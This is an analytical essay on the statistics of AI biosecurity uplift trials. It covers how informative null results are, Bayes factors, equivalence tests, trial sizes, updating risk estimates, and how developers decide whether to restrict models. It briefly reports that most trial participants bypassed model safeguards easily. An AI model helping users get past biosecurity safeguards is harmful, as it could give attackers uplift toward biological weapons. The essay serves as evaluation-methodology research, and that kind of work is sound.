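Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that seeking statistical power or formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies". They argue that participants vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that the outcomes are too hard to measure. They also think that the people who will use these studies don't face a go or no-go decision and need to understand how AI changes what novices do. They would rather record the type and number of mistakes at each stage of a protocol.

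Some of their best findings needed no statistical test. While designing the study, they saw an earlier, multimodal version of ChatGPT repeatedly tell volunteers to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. A few such cases are enough to show that a model can fail in this way, and perhaps to suggest a safeguard.

The argument is weaker for the question of whether the model helps. The standard error already reflects differences between participants, so we should expect a Bayes factor near 1 when the group is very mixed, but we should still report it. Romero-Severson and colleagues do conclude that their results are consistent with uplift, and the Bayes factor shows that the results are nearly as consistent with no uplift. Developers also make go or no-go decisions. For example, Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule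 out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons.

A trial of ten people can rule out only an enormous uplift. If one of the five people in each arm succeeded, BF01 would be about 4 against a model that raises the success rate from 20% to 80% (an odds ratio of 16), but only 1.1 against one that doubles the odds. Graded scores would give somewhat stronger evidence. With five people per arm, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 standard deviations of the scores, or 0.83 after Dienes's small-sample correction. If both arms had the same average score, the data would be strong evidence against an uplift of 1.8 standard deviations or more and moderate evidence against one of 1.2, which would lift the average novice above 88% of the internet-only arm.

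Their advice on choosing a task also limits what a null result can mean. They recommend a task that almost nobody in the internet-only arm can finish, since a task that most people can do leaves little room for uplift to appear. This suits a trial meant to detect uplift. If the model doesn't help, however, nobody in either arm finishes, and the result is evidence against uplift only if H1 states an absolute success rate. If the unaided rate is practically zero and H1 is that a fraction q of people succeed with the model, then n people with the model who all fail give

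BF01 = 1 / (1 − q)ⁿ

If all five novices in a trial fail, the result favours no uplift by 32 to 1 over the hypothesis that the model would enable half of novices to succeed, but by only 1.3 to 1 over the hypothesis that it would enable 5% to succeed.

Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest that the number of people in the AI arm should be about the inverse of the probability that an attacker gives up after a failure. For an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, this means about 100 people, because they reason that the trial should detect uplift that leads to success about 1% of the time. But if all 100 fail, the same formula gives a BF01 of only 2.7 against a 1% success rate. To reach 10, 230 people would all have to fail.

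### Null results in medicine

Null results can be much stronger than this. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron (2023), in *Evidence of Lack of Treatment Efficacy Derived From Statistically Nonsignificant Results*, examined 169 non-significant main results that six leading medical journals published in 2021. For each result, they calculated a Bayes factor comparing no effect with the single effect size that the trial's researchers had assumed when planning the number of patients. This is the same type of Bayes factor as the one for a single size of uplift in the constructed trial of forty people. Across the 169 results, the median was 116 in favour of no effect. The Bayes factor in favour of no effect exceeded 10 for 117 results (69%) and 100 for 88 (52%), while 15 results (9%) favoured the planned effect.

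The high figures follow from how researchers plan medical trials. With the usual two-sided test, 80% power puts the planned effect 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the treatment does nothing and the observed difference is zero, BF01 is exp(2.8²/2), or about 51. At 90% power it is about 190. So a median of 116 is about what one would expect from adequately powered trials of treatments that don't work. By the same arithmetic, a trial with Active Site's 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds would have a BF01 of about 2 or 3 if the arms did equally well.

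BF01 depends heavily on the effect the researchers planned for. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron list a trial of celecoxib for colon cancer and a trial of a way to manage heart failure, with nearly the same hazard ratios (the rate of bad events with the treatment divided by the rate without it), 0.89 and 0.88. The cancer researchers had planned for 0.79, and their BF01 was 1.05. The heart researchers had planned for 0.70, and theirs was 9.6. If the heart researchers had also planned for 0.79, their BF01 would have been about 0.75, slightly in favour of an effect. Perneger and Gayet-Ageron warn that researchers may overstate the planned effect to make a trial look affordable.

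Hoekstra, Monden and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine*, calculated Bayes factors for 43 null results from one year of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. All of them favoured no effect, with Bayes factors from 2.42 to 560.9. The strength of evidence had a correlation of 0.72 with the number of patients, but only 0.29 with the p-value.

Null results with similar p-values can differ greatly in how strongly they support no effect. In one trial, 347 of 5,033 heart attack patients died after doctors opened an artery and removed the clot, compared with 351 of 5,030 after doctors only opened the artery. The p-value was 0.90, and the Bayes factor in favor of no difference was 77.7. In another trial, cancer screening with an added scan missed 5 of 19 cancers, compared with 4 of 14 without it. The p-value was 1, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7.

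Hoekstra and colleagues used the uniform priors that inflate evidence for no effect when outcomes are rare. With the normal prior on the log odds ratio, the Bayes factor for the large trial falls to about 12.6, which is still strong evidence, but only just, even with ten thousand patients. The Bayes factor for the small trial falls to about 1.6, which is still almost no evidence. The deaths were about as common as completions in Active Site's internet-only arm, so the example also shows how much a rare outcome increases the number of participants needed.

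Results differ in fields with smaller studies. *Bayes factor benefits for clinical psychology*, a review of research on children and adolescents, found that half of the non-significant results were worth no more than a bare mention on Jeffreys's scale and that 43.6% leaned towards an effect. About 61% of those came from analyses that used a stricter threshold to correct for multiple tests, as OpenAI did. Fertility medicine falls in between. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 trials, of which 22 favoured no effect by more than 3 to 1 and five were inconclusive.

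### Testing for equivalence

Unlike a significance test, an equivalence test starts by assuming that the effect is large enough to matter, then looks for evidence against that assumption. In *Making 'null effects' informative*, Harms and Lakens (2018) describe it, along with Bayes factors and Bayesian estimation, as a way to learn from a null result.

The analyst first chooses a margin, Δ, below which an effect in either direction is negligible. The analyst then runs two one-sided tests, one of the hypothesis that the effect is at least +Δ and one of the hypothesis that it is at most −Δ. If the analyst rejects both hypotheses at the 5% level, the effect is declared negligible. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −Δ and +Δ. The p-value for equivalence is the larger of the two p-values.

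Pawel and colleagues' reanalysis of cancer biology results shows how much stricter an equivalence test is than non-significance. The replication project had counted 11 of the 15 pairs of studies as successful because neither study was significant. With a margin of 0.74 standard deviations, which one textbook calls liberal, only four pairs passed the equivalence test in both studies. Fewer than half passed at any realistic margin, up to one standard deviation, and 11 would pass only with a margin of more than two standard deviations.

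The pair with three observations in each study fails the equivalence test badly, with p-values of 0.75 and 0.88, because both estimated effects lie outside the margin. Yet it met the project's criterion as well as any other pair. Pawel and colleagues point out that researchers can almost always "replicate" a null result by running a small enough study. An AI developer could likewise find no significant uplift from each new model by testing it on a handful of people.

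Only the pair with 34 and 61 observations has a BF01 above 3 in both studies, and it narrowly misses the equivalence criterion, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.04, so no pair passes both tests. Three of the four pairs that pass the equivalence test come from the paper with 514 and 1,153 observations, where the effects are small but clearly not zero. Pawel and colleagues decline to call either method better, because the two answer different questions. Unlike a Bayes factor, an equivalence test limits how often researchers wrongly declare an effect negligible.

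For a misuse trial, only the upper bound on uplift matters. The trial supports the claim that uplift is below Δ if the observed difference plus 1.645 standard errors is less than Δ. In the constructed trial of forty people, this sum is 0.2 + 1.645 × 0.63, or about 1.24 points, so the trial supports the claim that uplift is below 1.25 points.

If a trial only just passes a one-sided equivalence test, its estimate is exactly 1.645 standard errors below the margin Δ. The Bayes factor for no uplift over an uplift of exactly Δ is then at most exp(1.645²/2), or about 3.9, which is moderate evidence at best. A BF01 of 10 requires an estimate at least 2.15 standard errors below the margin.

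A trial may fail the test because the model helps or because the scores were too noisy, and the test alone doesn't show which. The Bayes factor does, because it falls well below 1 in the first case and stays close to 1 in the second.

### How many people a null result needs

An organiser can calculate in advance how many people would make a null result informative. Let D be the uplift that H1 proposes, in standard deviations of the scores, and let n be the number of people in each arm. The standard error of the difference is then √(2/n), and for an observed difference d the formula for a single size of uplift becomes

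BF01 = exp[ n × D × (D − 2d) / 4 ]

If the model gives no uplift, d is as likely to be above zero as below it, so its median is zero. BF01 falls steadily as d rises, so its median is the value at d = 0, which is exp(nD²/4). Setting this equal to 10 and solving for n gives

n = 4 × ln(10) / D² ≈ 9.2 / D²

For a null result to count, a trial needs 15 people per arm if the uplift of interest is large (0.8 standard deviations), 37 if it is 0.5 and 231 if it is 0.2. Halving the uplift of interest quadruples the required trial size.

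If the median Bayes factor is 10, half of the trials of a model that gives no uplift will fall short of strong evidence. The table also gives the trial sizes at which 80% of such trials reach 10, and the sizes for the one-sided equivalence test.

| Goal if the model gives no uplift | D = 0.8 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median BF01 of 3 | 7 | 18 | 110 |
| Median BF01 of 10 | 15 | 37 | 231 |
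| 80% chance that BF01 is 10 or more | 31 | 80 | 496 |
| 80% chance of passing the equivalence test at margin D | 20 | 50 | 310 |

These numbers are per arm, and the smallest are slightly optimistic because they treat the standard deviation of the scores as known. A trial can also support the null when there is real uplift. With 37 people per arm and a true uplift of half a standard deviation, BF01 would exceed 3 about 6% of the time.

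All of these figures assume that H1 names one uplift. If H1 instead spreads its weight around zero, the requirement is much larger, because many of the uplifts it allows are close to zero. With a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an observed difference of exactly zero, the formula reduces to

BF01 = √(1 + n/8)

A BF01 of 3 then takes 64 people per arm, and a BF01 of 10 takes about 790. For the one-sided version of this prior, the median BF01 also reaches 3 and 10 at these sizes. The evidence against a fixed uplift grows exponentially with the number of participants, so going from moderate to strong evidence requires twice as many people. Against a spread-out prior, the evidence grows only with the square root of the number of participants, and the same increase requires twelve times as many.

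A trial must be even larger if its outcome is yes-or-no and rare. If both arms have n people and succeed at the rate p, the squared standard error of the log odds ratio is 2/(n × p × (1 − p)). At the 6.6% rate of Active Site's internet-only arm, this is about 32.4/n. If both arms succeed at that rate, then with the normal prior on the log odds ratio, a BF01 of 3 requires about 260 people per arm and a BF01 of 10 requires about 3,200. If half of the participants could finish unaided, the figures would be 64 and 790.

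A wrong guess about that rate can make a planned trial much too small. At the 18.8% that the Active Site organisers expected, a BF01 of 3 would have required about 105 people per arm, not 260. Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilot studies to estimate the rate, and the existing pilots are too small for this. In the Los Alamos internet-only arm, one of five people succeeded on the first attempt, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 62%.

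Organisers can avoid guessing by planning for a number of completions instead of a number of people. If completions are rare and split evenly between equal arms, reaching a BF01 of 10 takes about 40 completions in total against a doubling of the success rate, 16 against a tripling and 8 against a fivefold increase. Getting 40 completions takes about 300 people per arm at a 6.6% completion rate and 1,000 per arm at 2%.

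Such trials would be expensive but conceivable. Righetti, writing for METR, put the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant, and said it took four people more than a year. If costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, a trial with 260 people per arm would cost about $6.5 million and one with 3,200 per arm about $80 million. These figures are probably too high, since Righetti says most of the costs are fixed. He considers skilled staff the main obstacle, and a larger trial would need more of them.

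### The 95% power standard

Vaccaro and colleagues propose that uplift trials should have at least 95% power, at the 5% significance level, to detect the smallest effect of safety concern. They reason that overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. By the rule for bare null results, a null result from a trial with 95% power favours no uplift over that effect by 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. This ratio does not take into account the size of the observed difference.

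With a one-sided test, this standard also prevents a non-significant result from favouring uplift. The effect of concern is 3.29 standard errors from zero, and the significance threshold is halfway between them, at 1.645. Every non-significant difference is therefore closer to zero than to the effect of concern, so BF01 is above 1 for non-significant results and below 1 for significant ones. If the model gives no uplift, half of such trials will give a BF01 above 220. For an uplift of half a standard deviation, the standard requires 87 people per arm. If the model gives no uplift, a trial of that size also has a 95% chance of passing the equivalence test at that margin. Vaccaro and colleagues advise running such a test after a non-significant result.

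The required trial size depends most on the smallest effect of concern, and their example is a fivefold increase. At a base rate of 6.6%, a one-sided test would need only about 45 people per arm to reach 95% power against a fivefold increase, fewer than Active Site enrolled. But that trial would have roughly 27% power to detect a doubling, so a bare null result would favour no uplift over a doubling by only 1.3 to 1. Active Site's planners and forecasters both expected the rate to roughly double, which is far less than a fivefold increase. To reach 95% power against a doubling, a trial would need about 440 people per arm. These figures are approximate, and Fisher's exact test would need somewhat more people.

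A ratio of five may still be right for some decisions, for example when unaided success is so rare that doubling the rate would lead to almost no additional successes. Anyone who chooses it should say that the trial will not test for smaller effects.

### Cheaper routes to an informative null

Scoring progress instead of completion reduces the number of participants needed most when completion is rare. Suppose people's progress follows a bell curve and the model shifts the curve slightly. If 6.6% of people would pass a threshold unaided, recording only whether each person passes discards about 73% of the information in their progress, so the trial needs about 3.7 times as many people. If half would pass unaided, it discards about 36%.

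To collect more data from each participant, Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing a protocol into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In their pilot, five of the nine people who reached the second day on their first attempt failed there, so they supplied no data on the third day of that attempt. With segments, researchers can see where the model helps and collect data from everyone on each part. However, one person's five segments provide less information than five independent observations.

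Testing people before randomisation can reduce noise from differences in ability. If scores on a short practical test correlate at 0.7 with the final scores, adjusting for them removes about half of the variance, and the number of people needed per arm for an uplift of half a standard deviation falls from 37 to 19. Such predictors may be easy to find. In Active Site's internet-only arm, people with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.95. Having each person work both with and without the model, as in Meta's hacking trial, can reduce the number needed by even more, but that trial had practice and carry-over effects, which a test taken before anyone has the model avoids.

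Stopping early can also reduce the number of participants a trial needs. The organisers enrol people in batches, recalculate the Bayes factor after each batch, and stop when BF01 reaches 10 or falls to 1/10. Testing a p-value after every batch would eventually produce a significant result for a useless model, because each test could give a false positive. The Bayes factor limits this risk. If the uplift under H1 is real, the probability that BF01 ever reaches 10 is at most 1 in 10, however often the organisers check, and the same limit applies to reaching 1/10 if there is no uplift.

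For an uplift of half a standard deviation, such a trial would stop after about 30 people per arm on average if the model gave either no uplift or exactly that much. A fixed-size trial with the same error rates would need 57 per arm. The sequential trial would run longest, about 42 per arm on average, if the true uplift were half the proposed one, since the data would favour neither hypothesis. The organisers must fix the effect prior before the first batch, because changing it between batches would remove the guarantee.

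Stopping early works best with tasks that take hours or days. Active Site randomised everyone at once and had them work in parallel for eight weeks, so there was no later batch to cancel. Long trials could instead recruit continuously. Righetti suggests this for periods that demand constant evidence, with new participants joining as new models come out, to keep pace with releases. Four new frontier models appeared during the Active Site trial.

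A continuous trial could also reuse its internet-only arm, since people without AI do the same task whichever model is being tested. Each model would still need a new AI arm, because results for one model are a poor guide to the next. With 200 internet-only participants already tested, a new model would need only about 21 people, instead of 37 in each of two new arms, for a median BF01 of 10 against an uplift of half a standard deviation. The old and new participants may not be comparable, though. Later recruits may be more skilled, or web search may improve, and randomisation doesn't prevent such differences between people who took part in different years. The organisers would therefore have to keep assigning some new recruits to the internet-only arm, and check that they perform like the earlier ones before combining the two groups.

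## What a null result does to a risk estimate

A Bayes factor compares two hypotheses, but a risk estimate usually has to cover several sizes of uplift. Before the Active Site laboratory trial, someone might have given a 40% probability to no uplift, 40% to an AI that doubles novices' chance of finishing the core tasks (a risk ratio of 2), and 20% to one that multiplies it by five. The trial's nine completions gave a Bayes factor in favor of no uplift (BF01) of about 2.5 against the doubling and 33 against the fivefold increase.

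The update divides each prior probability by its BF01, which is 1 for no uplift, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The three figures become 0.40, 0.163 and 0.006, which sum to 0.569. Dividing each by that sum gives 70% for no uplift, 29% for a doubling and 1% for a fivefold increase. The expected ratio, which is the sum of each ratio multiplied by its probability, falls from 2.2 to 1.3. Hong and colleagues did not report this update or the others below, which are calculated from the published counts.

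Nearly all of the fall comes from the fivefold increase becoming much less likely. Before the trial, the expected ratio was 1.2 above "no change", with 0.8 of that from the possible fivefold increase and 0.4 from the possible doubling. Afterwards, those contributions are 0.04 and 0.29. The trial therefore almost rules out very large uplift but leaves moderate uplift quite plausible. Active Site interprets the result in much the same way, as fairly good evidence against a large effect from a sample too small to estimate the actual effect precisely.

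Now take someone more worried, who began with 10% on no uplift, 50% on a doubling and 40% on a fivefold increase.

| | No uplift | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 | Expected ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 40% | 40% | 20% | 2.2 |
| First prior, after the trial | 70% | 29% | 1% | 1.3 |
| Worried prior | 10% | 50% | 40% | 3.1 |
| Worried prior, after the trial | 32% | 65% | 4% | 1.8 |

The null result raised the worried person's probability of a doubling from 50% to 65%, because it made a fivefold increase less likely and this person had put little probability on no uplift. The two people now nearly agree about very large uplift, but their disagreement about a doubling has grown from 10 percentage points to 36, even though both updated correctly on the same data.

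The estimate also depends on which sizes of uplift the prior includes. If the first person had put the 20% on a tripling instead of a fivefold increase, 5% would have remained on it after the trial. Using the pooled regression on all five laboratory tasks, instead of the nine completions, gives about 53% for no uplift, 47% for a doubling and almost nothing for a fivefold increase. These figures describe help on a typical task rather than on the whole sequence, and they give an expected ratio of about 1.5.

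### From a ratio to a risk

A risk ratio for laboratory work does not by itself give the probability of a disaster. One of the few published attempts to connect the two is a survey of forecasters about the Active Site trial. Parry and colleagues asked them how likely it was that a human-caused disease outbreak would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage in 2028, and how that probability would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models gave various results. The median answer was 0.3% if 5% of the AI arm finished the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if half did. Outbreak risk therefore rose by roughly 0.02 percentage points for each extra percentage point of success.

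With the first prior and an unaided success rate of 5%, these answers imply an expected outbreak risk of 0.42% before the trial and 0.33% after it. With the worried prior, the risk falls from 0.51% to 0.38%. The reductions are modest, about a fifth and a quarter, because the forecasters judged that even a fivefold uplift would only slightly more than double the risk. The calculation treats medians from different people as if they were one person's beliefs, so it indicates only the size of the change.

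The forecasters' actual update was similar in size. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 learned the result, saw one another's forecasts and answered again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial's result most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Part of that fall probably has nothing to do with uplift. The forecasters also learned that novices with only the internet did worse than expected, which is a reason to lower the risk estimate whether or not AI helps. But the question covered accidental releases as well as attacks, and a trial of novices provides little evidence about accidents in professional laboratories. That may be why so many forecasters didn't change their estimates at all.

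### Carrying the result over to a newer model

These updates concern the models that the trial tested, which developers released by August 2025. For a newer model, someone has to judge how likely it is that the result still applies. Call that probability w. The simplest way to include it is a weighted average:

probability for the newer model = w × (probability after the trial) + (1 − w) × (probability before the trial)

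If there is a 50% chance that the newer model's uplift is unrelated to the older models', w is 0.5. The first prior then gives 55% for no uplift, 34% for a doubling and 11% for a fivefold increase, with an expected ratio of about 1.8. The worried prior gives 21%, 57% and 22%, with an expected ratio of 2.4.

Doubt about whether the trial is relevant to the newer model mainly restores the possibility of a fivefold increase, which the trial had given the strongest evidence against. The Bayes factor against such an increase is 33 for the tested models but only 2.6 for the newer one. A larger trial of the old models would barely lower the estimate for the newer model. Even if it had proved that the old models gave no uplift, the expected ratio for the newer model would still be 1.6, compared with 1.8 after the actual trial.

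The formula also assumes that, where the old result doesn't apply, the person returns to the beliefs they held before the trial. Those beliefs may understate the risk, because newer models are more capable. If the half of the calculation where the old result doesn't apply uses 20%, 40% and 40% instead, the expected ratio is about 2.2, the same as the first person's before the trial.

The value of w depends on why the older models failed to help. If novices failed because they lacked hands-on skill, a better chatbot would change little and w should be high. If they failed because the chatbot gave bad advice, w should be low.

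### Why the AI arm failed at cloning

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and from RAND went through the AI arm's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on molecular cloning, the core task on which AI users had done slightly worse than the internet-only arm. Before any bench work, participants had to choose DNA fragments from a bank of 17 and pick a suitable method for joining them. A language model ought to be useful at this step because it can be done entirely on a computer.

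In the trial's original coding, 56 of the 60 AI users who requested any materials had requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to produce the correct DNA. This suggested that the models had led users to the right materials and that hands-on skill was the obstacle. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had ordered several fragments, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. They therefore recoded each person by the fragments in their last attempt.

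| Last attempt in the AI arm | People |
|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong fragments | 27 |
| Right fragments, wrong method | 4 |
| Right fragments and method, failed at the bench | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

More people went wrong on the computer than at the bench. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with the 21% implied by the original coding. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the 2026 models they tested no longer make several of these mistakes, and the mid-2025 models performed much worse with badly written prompts. They expect that a repeat with newer models could find more uplift.

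The recount also gives a rough idea of how much correcting the known mistakes would help. Suppose a newer model had given all 60 people the right fragments and method, and 41% of them had then succeeded. About 25 of the 77 AI users would have finished cloning, or 32%, against 18% of the internet-only arm, a ratio of about 1.75. This guess could be wrong in either direction. The people who found a workable plan in 2025 were probably more careful than the rest, so 41% may be too high for everyone, but a newer model might also help with the bench work. Still, it suggests that correcting the mistakes would produce something like a doubling, which the trial could not exclude, and not the fivefold increase that it did exclude.

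Other evidence from 2026 also points to a low w. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model tested beat the median human expert on all three tasks, though that benchmark measures models working alone. In hacking, Sperisen and colleagues' findings on the April 2026 models also suggest a low w. But the forecasters' estimates imply a high w. Parry and colleagues report that, after learning the result, the forecasters expected only 7% of the AI arm to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in 2030. However, Parry and colleagues also note that models have been outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations on benchmarks.

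No laboratory uplift trial with a comparison arm appears to have followed Active Site's February 2026 paper, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, still relies on the 153-person study for its laboratory evidence. Such trials are slow to prepare. The steps in Luca Righetti's account for METR include designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethics approval and recruiting participants. He thinks the next trial could go faster, but researchers would also have to work out how to teach novices to use each new generation of models well.

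### A large uplift on computer tasks

The result may not carry over to other tasks either, even with the same models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Participants in the AI arm could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4, all of which Active Site's participants also had. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

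Novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On a test of practical virology questions, they scored 0.277, compared with 0.051 for novices without AI and 0.222 for experts who had only the internet. On a coding task about DNA fragments, novices scored 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate overall, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

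The 4.16 figure is larger than the gain in accuracy, which rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4. Zhang and colleagues label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise accuracy from 5% to 18%, close to the result they report. A 4.16-fold increase would have raised it to 21%. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats 4.16 as a multiple of accuracy, and someone who entered it into a risk estimate as a risk ratio would overstate the effect.

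The interval implies a standard error of 0.24 on the log odds ratio. With the one-sided prior used for the Active Site trial, the data still favour some uplift over none by millions to 1.

Repeated answers from the same people weaken this evidence somewhat. Over two months, ten people without a science background answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which make up six of the eight sets, alternately with and without AI. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. If the published interval doesn't fully account for this repetition, the real standard error is larger. Even if it is twice what the interval implies, the data still favour uplift by about 27 to 1.

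The only set without a gain was a long virology design problem, where people without AI scored 0.582 and people with it scored 0.534. Everyone had received the published paper describing the system, so they had to read one source rather than find it. Some participants also missed part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this null result is weak. But it fits the idea that a model helps most where the comparison arm lacks the key information.

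These results are compatible with a null result in the laboratory. Finishing a laboratory sequence requires success at every step, so the gain from a model that improves success at one step is limited by how many people fail that step without it. If 60% of novices pass a step with the internet alone, even perfect help with it raises the number who finish by at most two-thirds. This assumes that novices who pass the step only because of the help do as well at later steps as those who would have passed anyway.

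The contrast on DNA fragments is harder to explain, because models of the same generation helped enormously in one study and misled people in the other. The tasks and the participants differed. Zhang and colleagues gave their coding tasks to people who could program, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2025 models depended heavily on good prompts. Models working alone often beat the novices using them, so the novices were not getting everything the models could offer, though an attacker with more practice might.

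### Experts and novices

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trials already described only partly support this. In OpenAI's trial, experts gained more than students, but in Meta's, expert hackers showed no gain.

Experts also matter because they start with a higher chance of success. Doubling a novice's 6.6% chance adds fewer than seven successes per hundred people who try. If trained biologists would succeed 30% of the time on the same task, a ratio of only 1.5 would add 15 per hundred. No model could give them a fivefold uplift, since their rate can't exceed 100%. A threshold set as a ratio therefore misses the group in which a small ratio adds the most successes. But there are far more novices than experts, and the total number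 of added successes depends on how many people in each group would try to cause harm, which no uplift trial measures.

A success rate can also miss the kind of help that experts receive. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents, which carry out multi-step work by themselves, can "raise the ceiling" by letting an expert test and revise many more designs. Suppose each design has a 5% chance of working. Trying ten designs instead of two raises the chance that at least one works from about 10% to about 40%, but a trial that compared success per design would find no uplift.

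The people who have worried a developer look more like experts. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says that Anthropic stopped several attempts this year by scientists to use its models for research that could contribute to biological weapons. According to a *New York Times* analysis, summarised by the Greek news site Enikos, some of the requests seem to have come from state laboratories. For such users, w should be low whatever the model, because Active Site recruited people with almost no laboratory experience.

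### How developers use uplift results

A developer can follow up a weak null result with another trial. Último Segundo reports that Anthropic did so after its inconclusive 2024 pilot, giving participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons, using either the internet alone or Claude without its usual protections. Those with the Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer errors that expert graders considered important. According to Zhang and colleagues, such trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Opus 4 under a stricter safety level, ASL-3, which includes automated systems that screen requests and answers and can block some of them.

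Anthropic acted because it could no longer rule out uplift. Under that rule, a developer needs evidence that uplift is small, much as in an equivalence test, and a null result from a handful of people isn't enough. Beam's developer in effect used the opposite rule when it took a non-significant difference to mean no material uplift.

In a very small trial, the decision to restrict a model depends almost entirely on which rule the developer uses. Suppose a model doubles novices' success rate from 20% to 40%, and the developer tests it on five people with the model and five without. The result will be non-significant about 97% of the time, so a developer who restricts models only when the uplift is significant would almost always clear this one. A developer who restricts models unless the trial rules out a doubling would restrict nearly every model tested this way, including models that provide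 no uplift.

### Unequal costs of error

A decision needs two quantities that the Bayes factor leaves out. Let L be the loss expected from leaving a dangerous model unrestricted, and c the cost of restricting a model, which legitimate users bear whether or not it would have helped an attacker. If the restriction works and p is the probability that the uplift is large enough to do harm, restricting is worthwhile when

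p × L > c

With the first prior, the probabilities worked out above set how large L must be.

| Uplift that would do harm | Model | Probability (p) | Restrict if L is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| a doubling or more | tested in the trial | 30% | 3.4 × c |
| a doubling or more | newer, w = 0.5 | 45% | 2.2 × c |
| fivefold | tested in the trial | 1% | 93 × c |
| fivefold | newer, w = 0.5 | 11% | 9.5 × c |

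Before the trial, restricting a model because of the fivefold risk was worthwhile if L exceeded 5 × c. Someone who fears only a fivefold uplift and puts L at 50 × c would have restricted the mid-2025 models before the trial, would lift that restriction after it, and would still restrict a newer model. Someone who puts L at 1,000 × c would restrict in all three cases, and someone who puts L at 3 × c would restrict in none of them.

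All three people should agree that the trial's BF01 against a fivefold uplift is about 33. The losses don't change the probability of seeing four completions against five under either hypothesis, so they shouldn't affect the Bayes factor. An analyst who adjusts the evidence towards uplift because a mistake would be terrible counts the harm twice, in the probability and again in the decision. Colleagues then can't tell which of the two they disagree about.

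The formula assumes that restrictions work. If safeguards stop only one harmful user in ten, the expected benefit falls to a tenth and L must be ten times as large. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty bypassing the safeguards. The reported percentages match fractions of 77, but only 57 people took part, so some people were apparently counted more than once. Evidence that safeguards are easy to bypass weakens the case for the existing ones at their current cost and strengthens the case for building better ones.

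### Acting on a weak null result

The precautionary view puts the burden of proof on developers. Zhang and colleagues argue that governments and developers must either show that deployed models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or install much stronger guardrails before wide release. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience for security, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. On this view, a BF01 of 2.5 against a doubling is far too little to justify removing a safeguard, because an unnecessary safeguard can be removed later but an outbreak can't be undone.

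No trial of the usual size could satisfy the demand for proof. Ruling out a doubling takes hundreds of people per arm, and the developer has replaced the model by the time the result appears. A restriction justified by the lack of proof can therefore become permanent without anyone having found uplift.

The opposing view starts from the most likely conclusion under the first prior, which is that the tested models give no uplift. Five novices also finished the core tasks without AI. The synthetic biologist Drew Endy of Stanford University told the *New York Times*, as Enikos reports, that the net effect of models such as Claude on present biosecurity risk is "relatively limited", although he expects this could change with models trained directly on biological data. Restrictions mostly affect people with good reasons to ask, since a filter that blocks questions about viruses also blocks vaccine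 researchers and students. One developer's filter also achieves little if a rival's equally capable model answers the same questions.

Hardly anyone has measured these burdens, so c is at least as uncertain as L. It also depends on the safeguard. A filter that covers a narrow set of dangerous requests has a much smaller c than withholding a model, so it can be worthwhile at a probability of harm too low to justify withholding. The Active Site result is a reasonable argument against withholding the mid-2025 models over a fear of fivefold uplift. It is a poor argument for removing narrow filters, because twofold uplift still has a 30% probability. It is an even weaker argument for removing them from later models, whose advice on cloning no longer contains several of the mistakes that held novices back in 2025.
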